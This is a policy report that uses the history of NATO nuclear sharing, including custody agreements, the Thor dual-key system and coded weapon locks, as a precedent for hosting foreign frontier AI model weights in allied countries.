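# NATO nuclear sharing and dual-key custody as a precedent for AI models hosted in allied countries

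## What nuclear sharing and hosted sovereign AI are

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement in which a state without nuclear weapons hosts another state's weapons, or would deliver them in a war, and takes part in planning for their use. The best-known example involves American weapons. According to NATO, the first American nuclear weapons for a European theatre of war arrived in September 1954, and some have been on allied soil ever since. Hosted sovereign AI is a newer and much more loosely defined idea. A country runs a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time) on machines within its borders, while the foreign company that built the model, or that company's government, keeps control of it.

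Nuclear sharing and hosted sovereign AI both try to solve the same problem. An ally wants to be sure of having a capability when it matters, but the state that has it does not want to hand it over. In this report, the state with the capability is the leader. It owns the weapons, or its companies build the models and its law governs them. The host is the state with the weapons or models on its territory.

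The leader also has a reason to seek a compromise, since a disappointed ally may develop the technology itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) describes American guarantees in the Cold War, including nuclear sharing, as crucial in dissuading allies from starting their own nuclear programmes. This claim concerns weapons that were never built, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the shared weapons and how much from extended deterrence in general, the promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary. The article also warns that American rhetoric and policy are now among the pressures on these arrangements.

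### Nuclear sharing in outline

The weapon is the B61-12, an air-dropped bomb with a yield of up to 50 kilotons, roughly three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States owns all of these bombs, and US Air Force personnel guard them at air bases in the host countries. In a war, American aircraft would carry some of them, and the host countries' pilots would carry others in their own dual-capable aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. The American president must authorise any use.

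Counts of the bombs are estimates. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that there were about 100 to 120 in January 2026, at six or seven bases in five or six countries. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), published in March, gives about 100 at six bases in five countries, rising to 120 if a British base already has some. The Federation of American Scientists also gives 100 to 120, but Kristensen and Korda work there, so all three figures come from one team's interpretation of official documents, press reports, satellite images and private conversations with officials.

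| Host | Base | Nuclear role of the host's own air force |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Kleine Brogel | Active |
| Germany | Büchel | Active |
| Italy | Aviano, Ghedi | Active |
| Netherlands | Volkel | Active |
| Türkiye | Incirlik | Contingency only |
| United Kingdom (weapons unconfirmed) | RAF Lakenheath | Planned for the 2030s, from RAF Marham |

Greece has a contingency role too, with a reserve squadron, but hosts no weapons.

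Nearly all the doubt about the total concerns Lakenheath. Walberque's Substack post *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath* argues that the United States flew an unknown number of B61-12s there between 15 and 18 July 2025, the first in Britain since 2008. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* cites US budget documents listing security and command upgrades that the base still needed before it could take on a nuclear mission. Kristensen and colleagues accept that the flights looked like a weapons shipment but doubt that the bombs were aboard, because the building work was unfinished. Flight patterns are decent evidence that something unusual moved but weaker evidence of what it was, so a range seems the right way to report the number.

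Britain is an unusual host because it has its own nuclear weapons on submarines. In June 2025 its government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join the sharing mission, and Kristensen and Korda count it as the sixth host on that basis. Others may follow. On 2 June 2026, Höller (2026), in *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*, relayed a Financial Times report of talks on new host countries, in which an unnamed source said that no agreement was imminent. Russia may have set up a similar arrangement in Belarus, whose president claimed in December 2024 to have "dozens" of Russian nuclear weapons, though Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence of warheads there as of January 2026.

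### Four things that "control" can mean

According to NATO's page on its nuclear policy, updated in May 2026, the United States maintains "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe, while the allies keep "political control of all aspects of NATO's nuclear deterrence". Both statements can be true only because "control" covers at least four different things, which different people can hold at the same time.

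Possession, or custody, means physically holding and guarding an object. The US Air Force has custody of the American nuclear bombs in Europe, which it keeps on host countries' bases under stockpile agreements between the US and each host government. Sovereignty over the land does not give a host country possession of the bombs stored there, so Germany does not possess any of the American bombs on its territory.

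Authority to use is the right to decide whether a weapon is used. The US president must authorise it. A 2022 NATO factsheet quoted by Kristensen and colleagues also lists as a requirement explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, the NATO body in which allies discuss nuclear policy, and names the British prime minister alongside the president. On paper, several governments therefore have a part in the decision, but the personnel with custody of the bombs answer only to the United States.

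Control also includes the ability to prevent use, whatever the rules say. The United States has this ability because it possesses the weapons and they have coded locks. Hosts have some of it too, since a government can order its own pilots not to fly. Türkiye goes further by not letting the United States base aircraft permanently at Incirlik, where an estimated 20 to 30 bombs are stored. In a crisis, American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs, or someone would have to ship them out. But a host that grounds its pilots stops only its own aircraft, and the United States has other aircraft and many other nuclear weapons. Being able to stop a weapon also doesn't give a host the power to fire it, so it doesn't reassure an ally that worries the president would hesitate to use one.

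The fourth thing is knowledge of plans: what the weapons are for, when the leader would consider using them, and what it would expect of everyone else. NATO shares this part most widely. Every member except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, founded in 1966, and most of them host no bombs. The group discusses policy, planning, force posture and exercises, in peacetime and in war. Knowing the plan lets an ally argue about it beforehand and prepare for its own part, but does not give that ally the bomb or a way to stop someone else from using it.

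On this reading, NATO's phrase "absolute control and custody" refers to possession of the weapons and the power to withhold them, while "political control" refers to who sets policy and who has a say in a decision. An ally that takes "political control" to mean "absolute control and custody" has misunderstood what it is getting.

### Model weights and three ways to offer a model abroad

In the AI case, a leader would be guarding a file. A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, measuring the errors in its predictions, and adjusting each number slightly to reduce them. To answer a question, a computer converts the question into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into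 words.

Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can do this without the developer. An encrypted copy is unusable without its key. The weights are expensive to produce, but the file is small. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model takes much more equipment than storing it.

Model weights, unlike bombs, can easily be copied. If the United States gave Belgium a B61 bomb, it would have one fewer, and it could in principle ask for the bomb back and count it on arrival. A developer that gives away a copy of its weights still has the original, and the return of the file would not prove that the recipient had kept no other copy.

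A developer can offer a model to a foreign country in three ways.

With access through an application programming interface (API), users send requests over a network to machines that the developer controls, usually abroad, and get answers back. The host has accounts, a contract and its own data. The developer keeps the weights and can change the model version, refuse requests or close accounts. This access can stop at short notice, as it did in June 2026 when two models from the American developer Anthropic were suspended.

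Hosted deployment puts the machines in the host's territory, while the leading country's developer or government keeps control of the model weights on them. The machines may belong to the developer, a local company or the host's government, and requests and answers can stay in the country. Weights hosted in Germany would be like the American nuclear bombs at Büchel, which are on German soil but in the custody of American airmen. A hosted data centre may have no such staff on site, and it is a hard technical question whether the developer or government can keep control of the weights when the host controls the building, the power supply and the police outside.

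In a weight transfer, the host gets a usable copy of the model, which it can run, modify and copy again. A licence may forbid some of that, but it is enforced through courts and diplomacy and provides no technical means of switching off the host's machines. Some developers transfer their weights to everyone by publishing them for download.

The four senses of control fall out differently in each:

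| | API access | Hosted deployment | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of usable weights | Developer | Developer, if its protections hold on the host's soil | Host, alongside the developer |
| Authority to use | Developer grants it by contract, under the leader's law | Contract and both states' laws divide it | Host, within any licence terms |
| Ability to prevent use | Developer; the host can block the service at home | Both: the developer can withhold keys or approval, the host can cut the power | Host, for its own copy |
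| Knowledge of plans | Developer knows what is coming; the host learns what the developer tells it | Depends on what the host negotiates | Host plans for its own copy, but not for the developer's next model |

"Plans" means something slightly different for a model than for a bomb. It covers when the developer will retire a version, what the next version will refuse to do, and in what circumstances the leader's government would step in. A ministry that has built its tax office around a model would want to know this well in advance. A developer that serves the model may, in turn, be able to see the host's queries.

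Only the middle column resembles nuclear sharing. API access is closer to promising an ally help from a bomber based in North Dakota, and weight transfer is closer to giving the ally the bomb.

### What "sovereign" means in sovereign AI

"Sovereign AI" is a contested label for AI that a state can run, govern or keep running by its own decision. A government that asks for it may want to store its data at home, host the machines at home, give its own courts and regulators authority over the service, or keep the service running after a foreign supplier withdraws. A deal can deliver one of these without the others.

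Suppose a host's health ministry uses a foreign model and the supplier withdraws it on a Friday evening. If the ministry bought local data storage, it still has every patient record but no model. If it bought local machines, it has working chips and possibly an encrypted model file that it cannot open. If it has local legal authority, it can get a court order on Monday, but perhaps against a subsidiary whose staff do not have the key and whose parent company is under a contrary order from the leader's government. To keep working through the weekend, the ministry needs the ability to continue without the supplier, which requires usable weights (or a substitute model ready to run), chips, and people who know how to run them.

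These also don't build on one another in a fixed order. A state could have some continuity without any local machines by holding its own copy of the weights and running it in a friendly neighbour's data centre. Hosted deployment as defined above supplies local machines, usually local data, and some local legal authority, since the state can regulate what is on its territory. It does not by itself supply continuity, because the leader keeps control of the weights. It can protect a government from a cut-off only if the agreement also says what happens to the weights when the supplier leaves.

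### The nuclear analogy in AI research

People have compared AI with nuclear technology for years, but most of these comparisons are not about nuclear sharing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and sorts them by problem. Some draw on the history of the 1940s, particularly the failed Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Others borrow from deterrence theory. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could wreck the other's infrastructure. Many debate an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The rest cover domestic safety rules and liability for accidents.

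A few of the 43 come close to discussing hosting. Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and Hatz connects that work to the feasibility of "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Ding's cases involve rivals guarding their own arsenals rather than allies hosting another country's weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", an adaptation of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons that would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. The proposal addresses which states get advanced AI and on what terms, but does not settle who would guard a model in a country that hosts it without owning it.

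The standard objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that the two technologies are too different. AI is general-purpose software rather than a weapon, private companies build it, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, warns of what will fail and widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. On this view, even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. That seems a good reason to study the precedent, but it does not justify copying it. A government that signed a hosting agreement modelled on NATO's would be copying it, so the objection still applies fully to that decision.

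Sastry and colleagues note that the risk of spread from releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. This difference matters for the choice between the three forms because it greatly weakens any nuclear analogy for weight transfer. It weakens the analogy for hosted deployment less, since the leader tries not to release the weights, but how much less depends on how well the protections work.

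None of the 43 works in Hatz's review, as Hatz describes them, takes NATO nuclear sharing as its precedent for AI. The comparison may still have been made elsewhere, since the review dates from August 2025 and covers work in English. It could also have missed a paper on hosted weapons, because the search terms that Hatz gives as examples include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" but not nuclear sharing or extended deterrence.

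## How American nuclear weapons are held on allied soil

### From a ban on sharing to stockpiles in Europe

American law after the Second World War left almost no room for nuclear sharing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, put atomic weapons in the custody of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also largely cut off the exchange of atomic secrets with other countries, even Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs. Even the American military did not have full custody of the weapons at its own storage sites until 14 years after the first atomic test in July 1945, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The study was once top secret and was released with many names and numbers blacked out.

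The United States sent weapons for American crews abroad with very little in writing. In 1947 the heads of the American and British air forces agreed orally to build storage sites in Britain, and in 1949 an American general arranged with the British air chief to bring in complete weapons. Winston Churchill later gave oral approval. Some non-nuclear bomb components moved to British bases in August 1950, according to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House summary of the custody question.

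Arming allied crews was harder, because it meant changing the law. In 1954 Congress let the Defense Department give allies the atomic information they needed for planning, training and defence against atomic attack. In 1958 it also let the president approve transfers of non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons. Section 92 of the 1954 Act still prohibited anyone, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon. Defense Department officials assured Congress in 1958 that the nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them.

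In December 1957, between those two changes, NATO's heads of government met in Paris and agreed to establish stocks of nuclear warheads in Europe. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik that October. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had worked out the division of labour in November. The United States would supply the custodians, and the host country would supply the storage sites, protect them from outside attack and house the Americans. In a war, the United States would release the warheads to NATO's supreme commander in Europe (SACEUR, always an American officer) for use by forces trained to deliver them.

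Much of the legal argument was then about the meaning of "custody". According to the Pentagon history, the Atomic Energy Act used the words "possession", "control" and "transfer", but not "custody", a term Secretary of State John Foster Dulles introduced when he offered the warheads to NATO. SACEUR's headquarters defined custody as enough American control over access that getting a weapon without authorisation would take "an act of force". Nobody specified how much force, so anything from a locked door to a battalion would meet the definition.

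Custody in this sense depended more on the chain of command than on nationality. In January 1969, state National Guard units manned over half of the active air defence sites in the continental United States, but they still could not have custody of their own nuclear warheads because their members were not Defense Department employees. A separate custodial detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

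### The agreements beneath a shared bomb

Before the United States could station a nuclear weapon for an ally's forces to deliver, it needed three kinds of agreement with that ally and the president's authorisation. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same three kinds of agreement as still in use, under slightly different names.

| Instrument | What it permits | What it obliges |
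|---|---|---|
| Agreement for cooperation, between governments | The United States may give the ally classified atomic information and certain equipment | Under the 1958 rules, the agreement had to wait 60 days before Congress, which could block it |
| Stockpile agreement, between governments | American weapons may enter the country for the ally's own forces | The United States keeps custody; the two sides settle costs, building standards, security and release |
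| Service-level technical arrangement, between armed services | The two forces may run the site together day to day | Each side takes on listed tasks, such as maintenance, transport, housing and procedures for moving a weapon from storage to target |
| Presidential authorisation, American only | The military may send a set number of weapons abroad | Commanders must stay within the numbers and conditions |

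A State Department memorandum of 28 February 1961 quotes typical clauses from stockpile agreements. One makes custody the responsibility of the United States and provides for American personnel in West Germany to exercise it. Another sets out who will direct the weapons once they have been "released by appropriate authority". No clause obliges the United States to release them at any particular time. An ally that signed therefore got a stockpile on its territory but no promise that its pilots would ever receive a bomb.

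The agreements did not explain how American control would work in practice either. That is covered in service-level arrangements that remain secret, although Kristensen and colleagues list some of their code names: Pine Cone for Belgium, Toy Chest for the Netherlands, Toolchest for Germany and Stone Ax for Italy. Early hosts do not seem to have pressed for details. The West German and Italian governments raised no objection to the stockpiles and did not ask when or how anyone might use the weapons, according to declassified records described in the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. The Dutch government signed its stockpile agreement in January 1960, also in secret, according to IMI's *Nukleare Teilhabe* (2021).

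In October 1962 President Kennedy tightened the process with an order on what officials called programmes of cooperation. A programme covered the secret information, aircraft or missiles, and nuclear weapons that the United States might provide to arm one ally's forces. Kennedy required presidential approval in principle before any part of a programme began, because it was difficult to refuse an ally the warheads once the Americans had trained its crews and supplied its aircraft. This approval did not authorise sending any weapons, which needed another presidential decision.

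### A bomb at Kleine Brogel

Kleine Brogel air base in Belgium is an example of how these agreements work in peacetime. A B61 bomb would arrive there on a C-17A, the only transport aircraft authorised to move the US Air Force's nuclear weapons. Crews would take it to one of 11 hardened aircraft shelters with a vault in the floor, and a lift would lower it into the vault. The aircraft that would carry the bomb can be kept in the same shelter. Each vault can hold four bombs, so the base has room for 44. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2023 that it held 10 to 15.

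The US Air Force's 701st Munitions Support Squadron guards and maintains the bombs, and would hand them over to the Belgian air force if ordered to. Under the original NATO rules, the country whose forces would deliver the weapon protects the site against enemy troops, saboteurs and paramilitaries, while the Americans control access to the weapon. This means the United States doesn't need to keep a large garrison at every base, and that most of the armed people nearby answer to the host.

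The squadron does routine maintenance on the base, where recent construction includes a drive-through building for the maintenance trucks. Under the 1960 rules, anything the site's facilities could not service went back to the United States.

Allied crews practise their part without live weapons. NATO's yearly nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, lasts two weeks, and one hosted by Belgium involved 14 countries and up to 60 aircraft. Crews could do much of their training before the formal agreements were in place. In 1960 congressional investigators found that officials thought an agreement for cooperation was necessary only for fighter-bomber crews, and only for the last two weeks of their training.

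The United States would decide when to remove a bomb and would fly it out on an American aircraft, just as it brought it in. It has already withdrawn thousands of nuclear weapons from Europe, where it had more than 7,000 in 1971, 700 after the withdrawals that began in 1991, 480 by 2000 and about 180 around 2007. But removal can be politically awkward even when the weapons have little military use. In April 1975 President Ford ordered that no nuclear weapons leave overseas areas without his express approval. The Pentagon history also describes weapons that the military could have sent home but kept in one country, whose name is blacked out, as possible bargaining chips in negotiations there. Their removal was to be part of the final deal, which gave the United States a reason to leave them in place until then.

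### What Congress found in 1960

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress. Late in 1960, five of its members, led by Representative Chet Holifield, visited more than 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries from Britain to Turkey. In a letter to Kennedy on 15 February 1961, the committee warned about accidents and unauthorised use under a custody system that Holifield called "fictional" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

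The most troubling weapons were on allied aircraft. In January 1960, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe decided to keep some allied strike aircraft on alert with complete nuclear weapons aboard, and the procedures took effect that July. He authorised allies he considered capable to keep two aircraft per squadron ready to go within 15 minutes. Officials had told Congress in 1958 that the nuclear components would be kept apart from the aircraft, but these bombs were already attached to them.

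The rule for guarding them called for "a US custodian", in the singular. Kristensen and colleagues also describe at least one American staying with the weapons at all times, including when they are loaded on aircraft. The investigators thought one was too few even for moving a weapon, and a State Department summary of their study records a proposal for at least two American guards with each weapon in transit, regardless of what the host country provided.

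A lone custodian's ability to stop an ally from using a weapon depended on the type of weapon. With an Honest John, a short-range rocket, he kept the arming plug or the nuclear capsule, without which the warhead would not detonate. With the Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile, the Americans kept the arming plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. With a complete bomb under an allied fighter, the custodian had much less to withhold. He could refuse permission, raise the alarm or try to stop the aircraft physically. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the investigation found that allies could in some cases have launched weapons on their own, particularly from alert aircraft.

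American officials disagreed about whether the United States kept custody of a weapon once it was loaded onto an allied aircraft. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former chairman of the Joint Committee, held that loading the weapon made custody joint. At a February 1960 hearing on plans to arm allied interceptors, Holifield had accepted that an American beside a parked aircraft was almost as good as one guarding a storage bunker, but not "after the wheels are up". The Defense and State Departments insisted that American custody continued, because an ally would have to use force and break an international agreement to take the weapon.

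The departments' case was reasonable for a rocket whose arming plug an American held, but weak for a loaded aircraft, because an agreement could not physically stop a pilot from taking off. Their stronger argument was that an interceptor or strike aircraft that had to wait for its weapon might be too late. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (OpEdNews, 2020), a reprint of a National Security Archive briefing, quotes an official who considered it "necessary" to attach weapons to allied alert aircraft. Anderson proposed legislation to allow joint possession openly, but the Eisenhower administration resisted changing the law, arguing that it would limit American freedom of action.

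Congress had also missed a good deal of what the executive branch was agreeing to. The investigators' report, as extracted in the Pentagon history, lists several failures:

- The committee learned of SACEUR's January 1960 alert decision only after the procedures had taken effect in July.
- The United States had made stockpile agreements with some countries without any agreement for cooperation, the only kind that had to go before Congress.
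- In one partly blacked-out case, the Defense Department had gone ahead without a stockpile agreement or an agreement for cooperation, and without telling the committee.
- Defence planning, training and the build-up of allied nuclear forces rested mainly on arrangements that Congress had never reviewed.

The committee had a similar complaint about missiles. Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, writes that nobody officially informed the committee of the two-key system for American warheads on allied Thor and Jupiter missiles until it asked. The Defense Department still classified the system as secret after newspapers had printed photographs of it. Ramey was on the committee's side, but State Department records support the broader complaint. The State Department had negotiated the stockpile agreements, yet an official it sent to see some sites in the summer of 1960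 got no further than Paris because SACEUR objected. The department received the technical custody arrangements only on 30 January 1961.

Holifield also tried to delay an agreement for cooperation with Italy. On 6 January 1961 he asked the administration not to send it to Congress, citing the vulnerability of the Jupiter missile bases, the possibility of coups and a shortage of custodians. Eisenhower sent it on 17 January, three days before he left office.

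Kennedy responded to the custody dispute by pausing new deliveries of weapons for allied forces. He resumed them in April 1962, with an order to develop coded locks for the weapons. In October 1962 another order again permitted some loading of weapons on NATO alert aircraft, the practice that had alarmed Congress.

### Greece and Turkey in 1974, Incirlik in 2016

Holifield's worry about coups was reasonable. On 15 July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and on 20 July Turkey landed troops there. Greece and Turkey both hosted American nuclear weapons, and their soldiers were protecting American storage sites while the two countries were close to war.

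Later accounts hold that American commanders took weapons off alert aircraft in Greece and Turkey and put them into storage. The declassified text of the Pentagon history does not settle whether they did. It records that all weapons left one location on 18 July 1974, two days before the Turkish landing, but the location's name is redacted, and the date alone is not enough to connect the removal with Cyprus. There is no known record of either army trying to seize a weapon.

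The history shows that officials took this sort of danger seriously. In September 1975 a Pentagon memorandum noted that many in Congress thought the storage sites in one country, again unnamed, were vulnerable to being overrun in a war or seized in a coup. The history also shows that the ordinary process could be slow. On 24 August 1973 the Joint Chiefs asked to change a deployment because a site was vulnerable to "intruders and dissidents". The Secretary of Defense approved the request on 27 September, almost five weeks later, whereas the crisis in Cyprus went from coup to invasion in five days.

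The attempted coup against President Erdoğan by part of the Turkish military on 15 July 2016 came closer to the weapons. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base refuelled fighters flown by the plotters. Afterwards the Turkish authorities detained the base's Turkish commander, closed its airspace to military flights for a time and cut its outside electricity for about a week, during which the American forces used generators.

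Nothing on the public record shows that anyone tried to enter a vault, although some commentators later described the bombs as nearly lost. The electricity cut looks like part of the government's action against the plotters, not a move against the bombs. The Americans also had more protection than a single sentry, since a new security perimeter had been built around 21 aircraft shelters in 2015. Kristensen and colleagues note press reports that the Pentagon had reviewed plans to remove the weapons, but they saw strong hints that the nuclear mission continued in July 2023.

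The episode raised a more serious concern about the outer ring of security. The authorities detained the Turkish commander as a suspected plotter, and for a time the Turkish government controlled whether any military aircraft could leave. If the United States had decided that night to fly the bombs out, it would have had to get Turkish permission or use force.

### What the custodians could do against a host army

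A small American guard is most useful against a thief, a rogue officer or a mob. It can keep the vaults shut, call for help and keep Washington informed. Against a host government, its main value is political, because the government's soldiers could not take the bombs without openly attacking the troops of a nuclear-armed ally. Most governments would have good reason to avoid that. But a host army that accepted the consequences would outnumber the guard, and it would already control the roads, the outer fence and probably the power supply.

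According to the State Department summary, Holifield's investigators wanted in 1960 to have American vehicles always available to evacuate warheads, and independent American means to destroy them if evacuation failed. Unlike evacuation, destruction doesn't require an open road or somewhere to take the warheads, but the custodians must have enough time and be willing to do it on an ally's territory.

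Officials then looked for protection that would still work if the guards were overpowered. Pender, a State Department lawyer quoted by OpEdNews, thought that locks built into the weapons could "not preclude seizure", but would probably remove the main motive for it. An army that broke into the vaults and took the bombs would still need a code from the Americans to arm them.

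## How a shared weapon is released for use

### Two keys for Thor

Before coded locks existed, Britain and the United States used a pair of physical keys to require both governments' consent to launch the Thor missile. Thor was liquid-fuelled, with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. Sixty Thors stood on airfields in eastern and central England, all in service by April 1960. Britain owned the missiles and Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated them, while American officers kept custody of the warheads.

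An agreement of February 1958 made any launch a joint decision. Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, stressed to the House of Commons that the decision lay with the two governments, "not military commanders" (Hansard, 1958). That June, Prime Minister Macmillan and President Eisenhower concluded the Murphy–Dean Agreement, which set out how the governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads. Later prime ministers and presidents updated and reaffirmed it, according to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the agreement.

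The launch order would have reached each site twice. The RAF crew would get a coded message from the prime minister through Bomber Command, and the American officer on the launch crew would get a separate one from the president through the US 7th Air Division, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. The countdown took 15 minutes. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, give a launch control officer's account of its five phases:

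1. The crew checked the equipment and targeting data and started the countdown.
2. They drew back the missile's shelter, raised the missile and entered the targeting data.
3. They loaded the fuel and rechecked the data and valves.
4. They switched the missile to its own power supply and topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
5. Once authenticated launch codes had arrived, the officers turned their keys and the engine started.

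The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. The RAF could begin the countdown by itself and hold the missile at eight or two minutes from launch, but it could go no further until the American officer turned his key. Macmillan had told Parliament in 1957 that the Americans would have "negative control", meaning that they could stop a launch but not order one.

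The arrangement was easy to explain to the public. Time magazine described two pictures that had run in London and Paris newspapers. One showed an American major with the keys hanging from his neck, and the other showed the switch the keys fitted, marked "War" and "Peace".

The dual-key hardware was not fully reliable. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault on every missile. Another officer told Twigge and Scott that looking for ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them. Twigge and Scott think it possible that a British crew could have armed a missile without American consent. They consider it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have done so without British consent, because only one American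 took part in each launch. Britain, as the host, therefore had a stronger physical veto at the launch pad than the United States.

The keys also controlled only the launch, not the missiles' readiness. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, head of Bomber Command, had 59 of the 60 Thors at 15 minutes' readiness. He seems not to have consulted the Americans, although the 7th Air Division would have known. A rival watching the sites could have seen this as preparation for an attack, whatever the American officers intended to do with their keys.

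### Why the warheads went onto the missiles

Planners originally intended to store the Thor missiles' warheads separately and fit them only in a crisis. Getting the missiles ready would have taken 57 hours if the warheads came from a central store at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if they came from stores at the four main bases. With the warheads already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so officials concluded that a Thor without its warhead would be largely useless. In May 1960 they decided to fit the warheads permanently.

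While the warheads were in a guarded store, an ally would have had to break in, move a warhead and mount it. Once the warheads were mounted, the only real American control was one of the two keys. Twigge and Scott quote a warning to the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, about the legal difficulty this created. If holding one key gave the United States exclusive custody of the warhead, the ally could claim exclusive custody too, because it held the other key.

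### Jupiter in Italy and Turkey

The United States also supplied 30 Jupiter missiles to Italy and 15 to Turkey. Unlike the Thors, they came under SACEUR, NATO's supreme commander in Europe. According to *Turkish–American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1957–63* (Seydi, 2010), the Turkish missiles were at SACEUR's disposal in peace and war, but he could decide to launch them only with the consent of the American and Turkish governments. The Italian government wanted a similar but broader arrangement, with "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, in the National Security Archive's words.

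Adding an alliance commander made it harder to see who was in charge. Seydi calls the arrangements for ownership and custody "confusing", and even Britain, a close ally with missiles of its own, did not understand them. On 28 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, Macmillan's private secretary wrote to the White House to ask whether Turks or Americans manned the Jupiters, and whether the missiles belonged to NATO or were covered by a separate Turkish-American arrangement like the one for Thor.

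President Kennedy did not rely only on the consent rule during the crisis either. He told a Pentagon official to make sure the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent new orders to the Americans at the Turkish sites. They were not to fire without his direct, personal authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked them in response to American action in Cuba. When Kennedy checked two days later, on 22 October, the official assured him that the orders had been sent, according to History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*. Such an order works only if the people who receive it obey it and can make everyone else at the site obey it. The Jupiters in both countries were gone by the end of April 1963.

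### The missing key on alert aircraft

A Thor missile could not complete a normal launch without the American key, because the key switch was built into the launch system. The allied alert aircraft that had worried Congress in 1960 had no such physical control. Both governments still had to agree before a weapon was used, but the host country's pilot could physically use it alone.

The United States tried to make up for this with instructions. The Partridge Task Force, which reviewed the security of the weapons in Europe during the Berlin crisis, noted that commanders of nuclear-armed units had orders not to fire, or make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. According to OpEdNews, the task force thought the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to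 allies. It also noted that "permissive links" (coded locks) would help.

### Did Eisenhower want allies to have control?

It is disputed whether this weakness was an oversight or a policy. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that Eisenhower wanted the European allies to have effective control of nuclear weapons so that they could eventually defend themselves without a large American army, and that loose custody served this aim. Eisenhower gave this reading some public support in February 1960, when he said at a press conference that the United States should not deny its allies what its potential enemy already had.

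Several decisions fit Trachtenberg's account. The administration let the warheads be mounted on the Thors despite having the objection about exclusive custody in writing. It also let allied aircraft stand alert with complete bombs.

But each decision also had a straightforward military reason. A missile that takes 57 hours to prepare is of little use against an attack expected within 24 hours, as is an aircraft that has to wait for its bomb. The administration also kept an American key on every Thor, which would have been pointless if it wanted Britain to be able to fire the missiles alone. Its stockpile agreements did not oblige the United States to release any weapons.

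The disagreement is partly about how much to infer from what officials tolerated. The records show that officials knew custody was weak and accepted it for the sake of speed. The records are weaker evidence that the administration wanted allies to have effective control, meaning the ability to start a nuclear attack against American wishes. Eisenhower may have wanted that in the long run while his officials negotiated agreements that withheld it. Kennedy, who inherited these arrangements, wondered whether control of the allies' weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, but his doubt doesn't settle what Eisenhower had intended.

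### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy chose to enforce the American veto with a lock inside the weapon. His order of 6 June 1962, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying these locks, which became known as permissive action links, or PALs, for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

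Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memorandum on the choices a week earlier. Wiesner listed four things that a lock might be for, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stopping a single mentally disturbed person from setting off a weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a tense period or in combat
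- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought that the equipment available in 1962 would probably be decisive against a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. He did not think it could fully deal with seizure, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Nobody had developed one yet. He left the legal question out of his review.

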